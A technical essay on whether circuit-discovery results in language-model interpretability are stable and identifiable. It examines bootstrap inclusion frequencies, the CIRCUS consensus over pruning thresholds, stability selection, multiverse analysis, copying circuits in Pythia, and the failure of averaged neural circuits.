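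A *consensus circuit* keeps the edges whose inclusion frequency reaches a stated threshold. *CIRCUS (2026)* uses the same idea for runs that differ in their pruning settings. With a threshold of 0.80, the greater-than circuit would consist of the four edges on that list. One of them runs from MLP block 3 to MLP block 4, which has no outgoing edge in this circuit, and none of the four starts at the input. The most common edge from the input has a frequency of only 0.55, so any higher threshold gives a circuit that receives no information about the prompt. A working circuit needs a route from the input, but the circuits found in these runs evidently did not all use the same one.

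### Why a frequency is not yet a posterior

The bootstrap does not supply the prior or the likelihood needed for a posterior. How often an edge enters the circuit also depends on the cut-off. In the earlier table, the edge with a true score of 0.011 and the larger spread enters the circuit in 82 per cent of runs with 100 prompts. Raising the cut-off from 0.010 to 0.012 reduces this to 18 per cent for the same model and data.

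*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a simple network. Two components, A and B, each copy a binary input, and the network outputs 1 if either is 1. A alone, B alone and both together all reproduce the correct output when researchers ablate the rest of the network by setting it to zero.

Suppose that the clean input is 1, the corrupted input is 0, and researchers score each component by patching it alone. Patching either A or B changes nothing, because the other still carries the 1. Both therefore score zero on every prompt and have an inclusion frequency of 0 in every bootstrap. A posterior based on faithfulness, with equal prior weights, instead gives each of the three working circuits a probability of one third, so A has an inclusion probability of 0.67.

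Further tests show that the bootstrap's answer was wrong, even though its results were perfectly stable. If researchers set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. The reverse test rules out the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both components remains, so A's inclusion probability rises to 1.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could obtain a true posterior over graphs by adapting Bayesian methods for learning network structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* outlines an approach in which a prior could favour sparse or modular explanations, and researchers could choose the next experiment to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. The hard part is defining the likelihood, which neither paper does for circuits in a language model.

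### Using resampling to choose edges

Researchers can use resampling to improve a circuit even without a posterior. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, for an open comparison of circuit-finding methods. They found that 9.1 per cent of edges for IOI in GPT-2 had positive scores in some samples and negative in others, meaning that these edges seemed to help the model on some sets of prompts and hurt it on others.

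They drew ten bootstrap resamples, computed each edge's average score in every resample, and kept an edge only if the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lay clearly on one side of zero. Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten averages. This filter is more lenient than it looks. The spread of the averages is already an estimate of the sampling error, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be.

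The competition used two measures. The first rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model, and the second penalizes any difference from how strongly the full model prefers the right answer. Bootstrapping alone improved the first measure in all six combinations of model and task on the validation data, but worsened the second in four. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used bootstrapping only when optimizing for performance, together with a better search for the best set of edges. To match the model more closely, they controlled the proportion of positive edges instead. Each approach beat the baseline in four of the six combinations on the public test data.

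The resulting circuits are described as more faithful, but for bootstrapping this is true mainly in the sense that they perform better. An edge with inconsistent effects may worsen a circuit's performance and still be part of the full model's computation.

Another team averaged edge scores from several methods, a simple form of model averaging with equal weights. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's best version scored 2.43 on the performance measure for IOI in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Both scored 0.03 on distance from the full model. Averaging still produced a single circuit, so readers could not see where the scoring methods had disagreed.

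*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses resampling to obtain a stability guarantee. The method runs the search 1,000 times, deleting each example with a fixed probability each time. It keeps an edge that appears in nearly all runs, rejects one that appears in almost none, and makes no decision about the rest. The main experiments, on vision models, select neurons instead of edges, with a deletion probability of 0.6 and a required agreement of 95 per cent. Replacing one example can affect at most 40 per cent of runs, because the other 60 per cent would have deleted it anyway. A neuron that appeared in over 95 per cent of runs will therefore still appear in over 55 per cent.

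For IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached full accuracy with 13 per cent of the model's edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30 per cent, so many unstable edges were evidently unnecessary for correct answers. However, the guarantee covers only the search procedure, not the mechanism. In the network with two copies of the input, the method would certify that neither copy belongs in the circuit if its search patched one component at a time. Stronger guarantees also leave less data for each run. To cover 59 changed examples, each run has to delete nearly 99 per cent of the data set.

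### Instability and non-identifiability

In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between bootstrapped circuits sometimes clustered around more than one value. A search that alternated between distinct circuits would produce this pattern, but so could a few borderline edges. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the instability as only a possible symptom of non-identifiability.

Adding prompts can show how much of the instability is sampling noise. In vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits became steadily more stable as the data set grew. But adding prompts does not test for non-identifiability, because a fixed search may settle on one of several working circuits. To find the others, researchers have to change the search, as in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, or test how the model responds to damage.

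### The dead salmon

A stable result may also be an artefact of the method. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the resulting false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability researchers need a similar check, because several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The proposed test applies the same method to $B$ randomized versions of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

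$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

Here $T$ is any measure of how good the explanation is, such as a circuit's faithfulness. Twenty randomized networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if the real network scores higher than all of them.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues tested *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations, on the language model BERT and on 100 randomized versions of it. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers also carry grammatical information, but much of it is already present in the representations of individual words, and random layers preserve it.

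Randomizing the whole network tests whether the result depends on training at all, and randomizing one block tests whether it depends on what that block learned. A circuit could pass either test without being the only explanation, since two competing circuits could both score far better on the real network than on any random one.

The same test could make inclusion frequencies easier to interpret. The most frequent edges in the 330 greater-than circuits mostly connect MLP blocks to each other or to the output, and some of them might score highly in any network with this architecture. If an edge has a frequency of 0.9 in both the trained model and randomized copies, that frequency is not evidence that the model learned to use the edge for comparing dates.

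## Varying the pruning thresholds of an attribution graph

*CIRCUS*, a 2026 paper by Swapnil Parekh of Intuit, varies the analyst's settings instead of the prompts, which are what resampling changes. Parekh prunes the graph for a single prompt under several settings and scores each edge by how often it survives. He likens these scores to posterior inclusion probabilities.

### What an attribution graph contains

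The nodes of an *attribution graph* are mostly *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a token being inside an acronym. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) finds them by training a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for a model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Only about a hundred features are active at each token.

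The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens and the possible next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns at their values on the prompt, so that the weights into a feature simply add up to its input. The graph therefore shows what information the attention heads move, but not why they attend where they do.

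Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers have to prune. They first rescale the weights into each node so that their absolute values sum to 1. If $\tilde A$ is the matrix of rescaled weights, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$\tilde A + \tilde A^2 + \tilde A^3 + \dots = (I - \tilde A)^{-1} - I$$

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80 per cent of the total influence. They then recalculate influence on the remaining graph and keep the edges that account for 98 per cent. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary".

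*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same two thresholds. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps enough features to account for 95 per cent of influence, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops every edge whose weight is below a fixed size. The same threshold can have different effects on different graphs. In an image-generating model, *DifFRACT* (2026) found that pruning left a median of 310 nodes in graphs for image features and 493 in graphs for text features, because influence was more concentrated in the image graphs.

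### Counting the settings that keep an edge

An edge's score is the fraction of settings that keep it. Parekh calls an edge *core* if every setting keeps it, *contingent* if at least half but not all do, and *noise* if fewer than half do. The consensus circuit contains only core edges, which is a much stricter rule than a majority threshold.

The choice of settings needs care. Suppose that each setting keeps everything the stricter ones keep, plus one more edge.

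| Edge | Strict | Medium | Loose | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | kept | kept | kept | 1.00 | core |
| x | dropped | kept | kept | 0.67 | contingent |
| y | dropped | dropped | kept | 0.33 | noise |

The consensus is {w}, the same result as the strict setting alone, so the other two runs added nothing to it. The scores give no information beyond how influential each edge is.

Parekh avoids this by making one setting stricter on nodes and another stricter on edges. The first keeps 60 per cent of node influence and 99 per cent of edge influence, while the second keeps 90 and 95 per cent. The first might return {w, x, y}, where y is a weak edge between important nodes, and the second {w, x, z}, where z is a strong edge into a less important node. The consensus {w, x} then differs from both.

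The consensus may be less novel than it looks, because each of its edges has to pass the strict node threshold of one setting and the strict edge threshold of the other. It should therefore resemble the graph from a single setting of 60 and 95 per cent. The two can differ because the edge step recalculates influence after nodes are removed. With nine crossed settings, the consensus exactly matched one of them on only 8 of 50 prompts in one model and none of 20 in the other, but a difference of one edge is enough to prevent an exact match.

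### Results on Gemma and Llama

Parekh tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, small models from Google and Meta, with short factual prompts about capitals, arithmetic and trivia. The main measure, *influence retained*, is the sum of the absolute edge weights in the circuit divided by that sum for the whole graph. The table compares the consensus with two edge sets of the same size, both drawn from the edges that at least one setting kept.

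| Model and settings | Influence retained | Beats the top-ranked edges | Beats random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 3 nested | 82% | 50 of 50 prompts | 37 of 50 |
| Gemma, 5 crossed | 82% | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Gemma, 9 crossed | 81% | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Llama, 3 nested | 89% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 5 crossed | 88% | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 9 crossed | 89% | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

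According to the abstract, the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union of all settings. That figure appears to come from the run with three nested settings, in which 625 edges, or 2.5 per cent of the union, survived all three. In a nested run, the consensus is the graph from the strictest setting and the union is the graph from the loosest, so the factor of 40 is only the ratio of the sizes of two ordinary pruned graphs.

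The comparisons in the table seem inconsistent with the definition of influence retained. A random fortieth of the edges should retain about a fortieth of the influence at most, yet the consensus failed to beat random edges on 13 Gemma prompts in the nested run. No set of edges can retain more influence than an equally large set with the biggest weights, so the top-ranked edges must have been ranked by something other than weight. Parekh also reports that the core holds 78 per cent of the influence and the contingent edges 45 per cent, which add up to more than 100 per cent. The paper probably uses more than one measure of influence, and the win counts are weak evidence until someone clarifies which measure they are based on.

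The patching experiment is more informative because it intervenes on the model. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer, then measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the consensus nodes and 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. Patching every node in the union gave a shift of 34.2, so the shift from the consensus nodes was 57 per cent as large and the shift from the random nodes 20 per cent.

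A third group, which Parekh matched to the consensus nodes on influence, moved the output by only 1.6, which is oddly less than random nodes did. Perhaps the consensus already contained all the most influential nodes, which left no good matches outside it. The summary of the nested run also lists the same gap of 17.8 between consensus and matched nodes, so the experiment may have just tested the nodes kept at the strictest setting. In that case, it shows that influential nodes matter, but not that agreement between settings adds anything. It also patches nodes, so it can't confirm individual edges.

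Stability predicted the effect of ablation only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.29. This may be partly because the figure also comes from the three-setting run, where the score can take only three values. Redundancy may also contribute. In the same two models, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that ablating a single transcoder feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama were exceptions. Ameisen and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it, but they used a different model and measured effects on features, so the two correlations are not directly comparable. In a larger run, edges that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one, so it would be worth checking whether stability predicts ablation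 effects any better than influence does.

Parekh also chose the best single setting for each prompt with hindsight, and it beat the consensus on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of 20 Llama prompts. Parekh argues that nobody could identify this setting in advance without knowing the right answer. That would be a good defence if the comparison measured success at finding the true mechanism, but it measures influence retained, which the analyst can calculate for every setting from the graph alone. The loss is small, though, because the consensus was within 2 per cent of the best setting. Averaging had a better justification in growth economics, where it improved predictions for left-out countries. The equivalent here would be to test whether consensus edges predict the effects of interventions on new prompts.

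### What a frequency across settings measures

The score has the same form as an inclusion probability, but it gives every setting equal weight, whereas posterior weights change with the evidence. Because the score doesn't use a likelihood, a setting that produces a terrible circuit counts as much as one that produces an excellent circuit. Parekh acknowledges that the score is only a frequency within the chosen family of settings. He says he preferred counting to a fully Bayesian treatment because the grid of thresholds is small. A small grid reduces the computation, but the score still has no likelihood with which to weight the settings.

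The family of settings plays the same role as a prior in model averaging. Suppose an edge survives only when the node threshold is at least 80 per cent, whatever the edge threshold. In a grid with node thresholds of 60, 80 and 90 per cent and three edge thresholds, it survives in 6 of 9 settings and counts as contingent. With node thresholds of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, it survives in 3 of 9 and counts as noise, although the model, the prompt and the weight of the edge are the same.

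The analogy has a more basic problem, which is that economists who run different growth regressions disagree about what affects growth, while two analysts who prune the same graph at 60 and 90 per cent may agree on every edge weight and differ only in how much detail they want to show. A low score therefore suggests that an edge is minor or leads to a minor node. It is not the probability that the edge is absent from the mechanism, and calling it "noise" is misleading.

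Inclusion probabilities can also be compared with their prior values, but a score of 0.5 across pruning settings has no such baseline because nobody has worked out what score to expect for an edge that has no effect.

The scores also do not cover choices that every setting shares, such as the prompt, the frozen attention patterns and the transcoder. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) changed how a transcoder distributes its active features across layers, and the replacement score rose from 0.58 to 0.62. This score measures how much of the route to the output runs through features instead of error nodes. An edge could remain in the graph under all 25 pruning settings but be absent with a different transcoder.

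### Stability selection and its lost guarantees

Parekh adapted the method from *stability selection*, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, developed for choosing variables. The analyst draws a random half of the data, runs a selection method on it, and repeats this about 100 times. Variables that appear in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs count as stable. If the method selects an average of $q$ variables out of $p$, the expected number of false selections satisfies

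$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

One of their data sets had 4,088 genes. If a method selects 57 of them on average and the threshold is 0.9, the analyst should expect no more than one false selection. (*CIRCUS* describes this as control of the false discovery rate, the share of selections that are false, but the theorem limits their number.)

The proof assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant variables are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that the method treats them all alike. Parekh says the guarantee does not carry over because exchangeability fails. But Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by splitting the data into complementary halves. Their bound limits the number of rarely selected variables that pass the threshold, rather than the number of irrelevant ones. If a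 method selects 50 of 1,000 variables, a threshold of 0.6 keeps at most a quarter of the variables that the method would otherwise have chosen despite their below-average selection probabilities.

Even this weaker guarantee holds only for random halves of a set of independent observations. Pruning thresholds are not observations, and a single prompt cannot be split in half, so neither bound applies to *CIRCUS*. Also resampling the prompts could restore some of the protection.

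The two methods also treat the analyst's settings in nearly opposite ways. Stability selection can vary the penalty on extra variables too, but it scores each variable by its highest selection frequency under any penalty. The strict consensus drops an edge if even one setting omits it, just as a single regression could disqualify a variable in extreme bounds analysis. Adding settings can therefore shrink the core but never enlarge it. With 25 settings, the core had roughly 180 to 265 edges, compared with 625 in the three-setting run.

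Resampling measures how often a procedure selects a variable, which is different from the probability that the variable matters. *Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities* (Nouraie, Smith and Muller, 2024) gives each variable's selection probability a prior and updates it with the number of runs that selected the variable. With a flat prior, nine selections in nine runs give a posterior mean of 10/11, or about 0.91. The calculation treats the runs as independent, but overlapping halves of one data set are not independent, and nine hand-picked thresholds are not random draws. Nouraie et al. also interpret the result as the probability that the variable is relevant, although it only describes how often the procedure selects the variable.

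As in growth regressions, variables that substitute for each other can split the selections between them, so that each looks unimportant. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) calls this "vote splitting". A similar error could occur in an attribution graph if two near-duplicate features share the influence that one would have had, and both fall below the pruning threshold.

### Multiverse analysis

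A closer counterpart to *CIRCUS* is *multiverse analysis* in psychology, which Steegen et al. (2016) proposed to make arbitrary choices visible. The analyst runs every reasonable combination of data-processing choices and shows all the results. Their example was a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity in opposite directions depending on whether they are single. The original researchers had to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, whom to exclude, and whether someone "dating or involved with only one partner" is single.

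The published analysis of the first study had a p-value of 0.012, but when Steegen et al. ran 120 combinations of choices, only 7 gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 did, and the result depended heavily on how the researchers had classified relationships. A clearer survey question would remove the ambiguity in that classification.

Steegen et al. deliberately offered no single score and no cut-off for calling a result robust. *CIRCUS* uses both, and they hide useful information. A score of 0.67 does not show which threshold matters, whereas a small grid could show that an edge disappears whenever the node threshold is 60 per cent. Researchers can also use the grid to test broader claims. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely match single neurons, and that in late layers the share of such features in attribution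 graphs was roughly the same at three pruning strengths. This finding holds when the threshold changes, even if many individual edges disappear.

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss the "illusion of probability", readers' assumption that the most frequent results are the most likely to be right. Some analyses may be less credible than others, and several near-identical ones can make a result look better supported than it is. Rohrer and colleagues also argue that a multiverse is a poor basis for conclusions if its analyses answer different questions. This problem arises in pruning if one setting is meant to show the main routes to the output and another to show nearly all of them.

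Restricting which analyses are included can change whether a finding looks robust. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) reexamined three well-known multiverses and kept only the specifications that fit a causal account someone would defend. One finding still looked fragile, another no longer did, and the third's instability came from specifications that no such account supported. Circuit researchers would likewise need to defend each pruning setting before including its results.

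Analysts would also need a way to weight the remaining settings. Feldkircher, Prostmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Which Text Matters*, object that multiverse methods "stop short of inference" because they show that results vary without showing which specifications the data support. In regression, model averaging weights specifications by how well the data support them. For pruned graphs, analysts could weight each setting by how accurately its circuit predicts the effects of interventions on held-out prompts. The scores would then depend on evidence about the model as well as on the choice of thresholds.

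## Copying in Pythia models, where different edges do the same work

Circuits also depend on the inputs that researchers use to find them. Makou and colleagues tested whether finding different circuits for common and rare words means that a model handles the two kinds of word differently. In Pythia, a family of language models whose training text is public, they found that circuits with quite different edges performed almost the same function.

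### Copying common and rare words

Each prompt is a string of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target, which followed those five words the first time. The task requires no understanding of language, and the rule is the same for all words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

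They counted how often each word appears in the training text and chose four frequency bands of 703 words each, with the same mix of word lengths. For a control condition, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The four larger models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copied the right word at least 92.9 per cent of the time in every band. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, did so only 30 to 67 per cent of the time, so its results are harder to interpret.

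The team found the circuits with ACDC, which prunes edges one at a time. The corrupted prompts replaced the repeated five words with random words from the same band, so the model had nothing to match. The team chose one deletion threshold per model on the control prompts and applied it to every band, so differences between bands could not come from the threshold. They ran each search on three independent sets of prompts, which produced 75 circuits across five models and five conditions.

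ACDC is slow, taking about 736 GPU-hours for the full set, but the faster EAP-IG did badly here. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits got only 2 to 15 per cent of prompts right, compared with 88 to 96 per cent for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the edges it keeps may not join up into a working path through the model.

### Circuits that look specialized

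In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.37, and just 27 per cent of the edges in a set of five circuits appeared in all five. Rare-word circuits were larger than common-word circuits in the four larger models. They also worked on a wider range of prompts. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 per cent accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were only 72 per cent accurate on the rarer ones. Someone who had only one circuit per band could easily have concluded that the model has extra mechanisms for rare words.

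The repeated searches make that explanation less convincing. Within a model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.39 on average, barely more than two from different bands. The difference was between 0.01 and 0.03 in every model. It was statistically significant, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps, but most of the variation came from something else.

### Testing circuits on each other's words

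The circuits don't seem to be specialized, since they did almost as well on words from other bands as on words from their own. In the largest model, the average circuit got 88 per cent right on its own band and 86 per cent on the others, and the gap was just as small in the other models.

Makou and colleagues also describe a sharper test, which adds a band's specific edges to the edges that all five conditions share. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 per cent of the improvement on their own band. But in every model, the improvement on their own band equals the difference in accuracy between the shared edges and the full circuit, to three decimal places. The test therefore seems to have added all of a circuit's other edges, including those found in four of the five conditions, which would be unlikely to help only one band.

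The small advantage on a circuit's own band may be real. Makou and colleagues attribute it to the patching method because it disappears when they set the signals outside the circuit to zero. But zeroing also cuts the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, which leaves little to compare. Replacing the signals with their averages kept the models working. The advantage in those three models was then 5 to 7 percentage points, up from 2 to 3 under ordinary patching, though it was not statistically significant.

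A simpler explanation for the greater versatility of the rare-word circuits is that they are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Results from a second task, subject–verb agreement, support this. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on that task, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

The team next replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band and checked whether the model now gave the other prompt's target. It did so at least 94 per cent of the time in the four larger models, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. The bands therefore share a format for representing the answer. This is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer, because the figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. Different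 computations could have arrived at the same result by then.

To check that these tests could detect a difference, the team built a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the network should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the last word, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads destroyed the copying but left the memorized answers intact, while ablating MLPs did the reverse.

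The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This check is useful, but a split between attention heads and MLPs is a very large difference. The tests might still miss a subtle one, especially if two bands use the same edge at different positions in the prompt, because ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at all positions together.

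The models do process rare words differently in one respect. They settle on the answer later, 78 to 90 per cent of the way through their layers, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common words. The circuits reproduce this delay closely, but comparing their edges would not reveal it.

### Testing edges or testing components

How good a circuit looks depends heavily on what the test leaves intact. Suppose a circuit includes two of an attention head's 50 outgoing edges. *Edge-level evaluation* keeps the clean signal on those two edges and patches the other 48. *Source-level evaluation* keeps it on all 50, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies work at the level of sources or whole components.

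They applied both tests to the edges that appeared in all five conditions. The table compares the results with the full circuits' edge-level accuracy.

| Model | Full circuits | Edges in all five conditions, edge-level | Edges in all five conditions, source-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% |
| 160M | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% |
| 410M | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% |
| 1B | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% |
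| 1.4B | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% |

In the largest model, source-level evaluation raises the score by 85 percentage points. An analyst who used only this test would think the shared edges were nearly perfect, although on their own they fail seven times out of eight. Source-level evaluation is reasonable for a claim about components, such as that a certain set of heads is enough for copying. It can't support a claim about which connections between components matter, such as an edge's inclusion frequency.

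### Unanimity and majority

The edges found in all five conditions retain 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closes at least 99 per cent of the remaining accuracy gap in the four larger models. In the largest, it raises accuracy from 12 to about 92 per cent, slightly above the full circuits' 88.

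A simple calculation shows why the two rules give such different results. Suppose that copying needs five particular edges and that each search finds each of them with probability 0.9, independently. The chance that all five edges appear in all five conditions is

$$0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$$

An edge has a 99 per cent chance of appearing in at least three conditions, so the chance that all five edges pass the majority rule is

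$$0.991^{5} \approx 0.96$$

The more searches are run, the less likely an edge is to appear in all of them, which is also a problem for the strict consensus in *CIRCUS*. The problem is probably worse in larger models because they have more alternative routes, so each search has more ways to leave out a given edge.

The unanimous edges connect most of the heads in a well-known copying mechanism, in which some heads record which word came before each position, and *induction heads* use that record to find an earlier match and copy the word after it. In the largest model, each of the 25 heads with the attention pattern expected of induction heads has at least one unanimous edge. Unanimity therefore seems to be a good way to find the most important parts of a mechanism, though not to assemble a working circuit.

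Edges found in only one condition look like by-products of the search, because 87 to 93 per cent of them appeared in only one of the three repeats. The majority sets exclude all of them and lose almost no accuracy. This is better evidence against specialization than the test that added edges to the core.

However, the majority sets for copying do not seem to be one circuit that works for every band. Makou and colleagues appear to have made a separate set for each band by keeping the edges of its circuit that at least two other conditions also selected. In the largest model, these sets had an average overlap of 0.66. For subject–verb agreement, the team made a single majority set from each group of five circuits, and it retained between 99.6 and 103.8 per cent of the circuits' accuracy on average. This supports a majority circuit more directly, though on an easier task with only two possible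 answers.

### The median probability model

Statisticians have justified a similar rule. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal Predictive Model Selection*, considered an analyst who would like to average over many regressions but has to choose one for repeated use. They showed that the best regression for prediction is often the *median probability model* rather than the obvious choice, the one with the highest posterior probability. The median probability model contains every variable with a posterior inclusion probability of at least one half.

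The best single regression is the one whose predictions are closest to the average over all of them. Suppose that the variables are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and that variable $i$ has the same estimated coefficient $\beta_i$ in every regression that includes it. If its inclusion probability is $p_i$, its averaged coefficient is $p_i\beta_i$, because it counts as zero in the other regressions. Including the variable misses this average by $(1-p_i)\beta_i$, and leaving it out misses by $p_i\beta_i$. The squared distance between regression $M$ and the average is then proportional to

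$$R(M) = \sum_{i \in M} (1-p_i)^2\beta_i^2 + \sum_{i \notin M} p_i^2\beta_i^2$$

Including variable $i$ in the regression adds less to this sum than leaving it out when $p_i$ is above one half, and more when $p_i$ is below.

Barbieri and Berger called the conditions for their result "fairly severe". They prove it for linear regressions with squared-error loss, mainly when the variables are uncorrelated or when each regression adds one variable to the previous one. The selected set also has to be among the candidates. It always is if the analyst allows every combination of variables, or allows some variables only alongside certain others.

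Working circuits do not have this structure, because an edge needs another edge to bring it a signal, and any of several edges might do so. A threshold can therefore keep common edges but leave no path from the input, as happened at 0.80 for the greater-than circuits. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) remarks that nobody seemed to have extended the median model beyond linear models. The theorem makes the majority rule sensible to try on circuits, but only a test can show whether the resulting circuit works.

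The median rule can also fail for regressions when variables duplicate each other. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) studies a regression with several identical copies of one variable. With a g-prior and uncorrelated other variables, the copies "act jointly as one variable", and the best model includes at least one copy if the probability that at least one belongs is above one half. If three copies each have an inclusion probability of 0.3 and never appear together, the probability that one of them belongs is 0.9, but the median rule drops all three.

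Correcting the prior for duplicates can make this worse. To give a group of $k$ copies the same prior inclusion probability $\theta$ as any other variable, the analyst gives each copy

$$1-(1-\theta)^{1/k}$$

If $\theta$ is 0.5 and there are five copies, each copy starts at only 0.13. This gives the group a fair chance but makes each copy less likely to reach one half on its own, so an analyst who makes this correction needs to apply the threshold to the group.

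Barbieri and colleagues found that correlation usually reduced the median model's predictive accuracy only slightly, and reduced the most probable model's more. But a model can predict almost as well and still be badly wrong about the mechanism, because if it drops every copy, it leaves out a step.

### When an average of working circuits fails

More generally, neuroscientists have documented that the average of several working circuits may not work. Many of their examples come from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated one of its rhythms, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. They made 20,250,000 model circuits by varying the strengths of seven connections and using several versions of each neuron.

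About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The team then required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the range measured in 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent. In these circuits, six of the seven connections could take any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh was above 3 nanosiemens, the second-lowest non-zero setting, in only 0.1 per cent of them. Comparing the circuits showed that the seventh connection had to be weak, which no single circuit could have shown.

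Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can settle how much real neural circuits vary. It can't on its own, because it shows only which settings would work. But real neurons do vary, as Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) found in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. They measured three potassium conductances, which determine how easily current flows through a cell's membrane, in the same neuron in each of 22 crabs. Each conductance varied about three- to fourfold.

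They then simulated 2,000 neurons with random values for five conductances and selected the 164 that fired one spike per burst. A neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. To fire more than one spike, a neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start the next spike and enough potassium conductance to recover from the last. Most one-spike neurons are low in at least one of these conductances, so they form an L shape on a graph of the two. Their average has a fair amount of both, so it lies outside the L.

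The distribution of each conductance had a single peak, so looking at them one at a time did not reveal two groups. Sampling near the average did not help much either, since only 28 per cent of 500 neurons drawn from within about one standard deviation fired a single spike. Inclusion frequencies for single edges have the same weakness as these statistics.

### Averaging predictions or averaging parts

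This objection applies to averaging the parts of several models, but not to averaging their predictions. Each of the 164 neurons fires one spike per burst, so their average prediction is also one. The prediction of three comes from a new neuron that was not in the group.

Averaged predictions also have a mathematical guarantee. If candidate $j$ has weight $w_j$ and predicts $\hat y_j$, and $\bar y$ is the weighted average of the predictions, then for any true value $y$

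$$(\bar y - y)^2 = \sum_j w_j(\hat y_j - y)^2 - \sum_j w_j(\hat y_j - \bar y)^2$$

The second sum cannot be negative, so the average prediction's squared error is at most the average of the candidates' squared errors. But the candidates must all predict the same quantity. Averaging the neurons' voltages at each moment could blur bursts that occur at different times.

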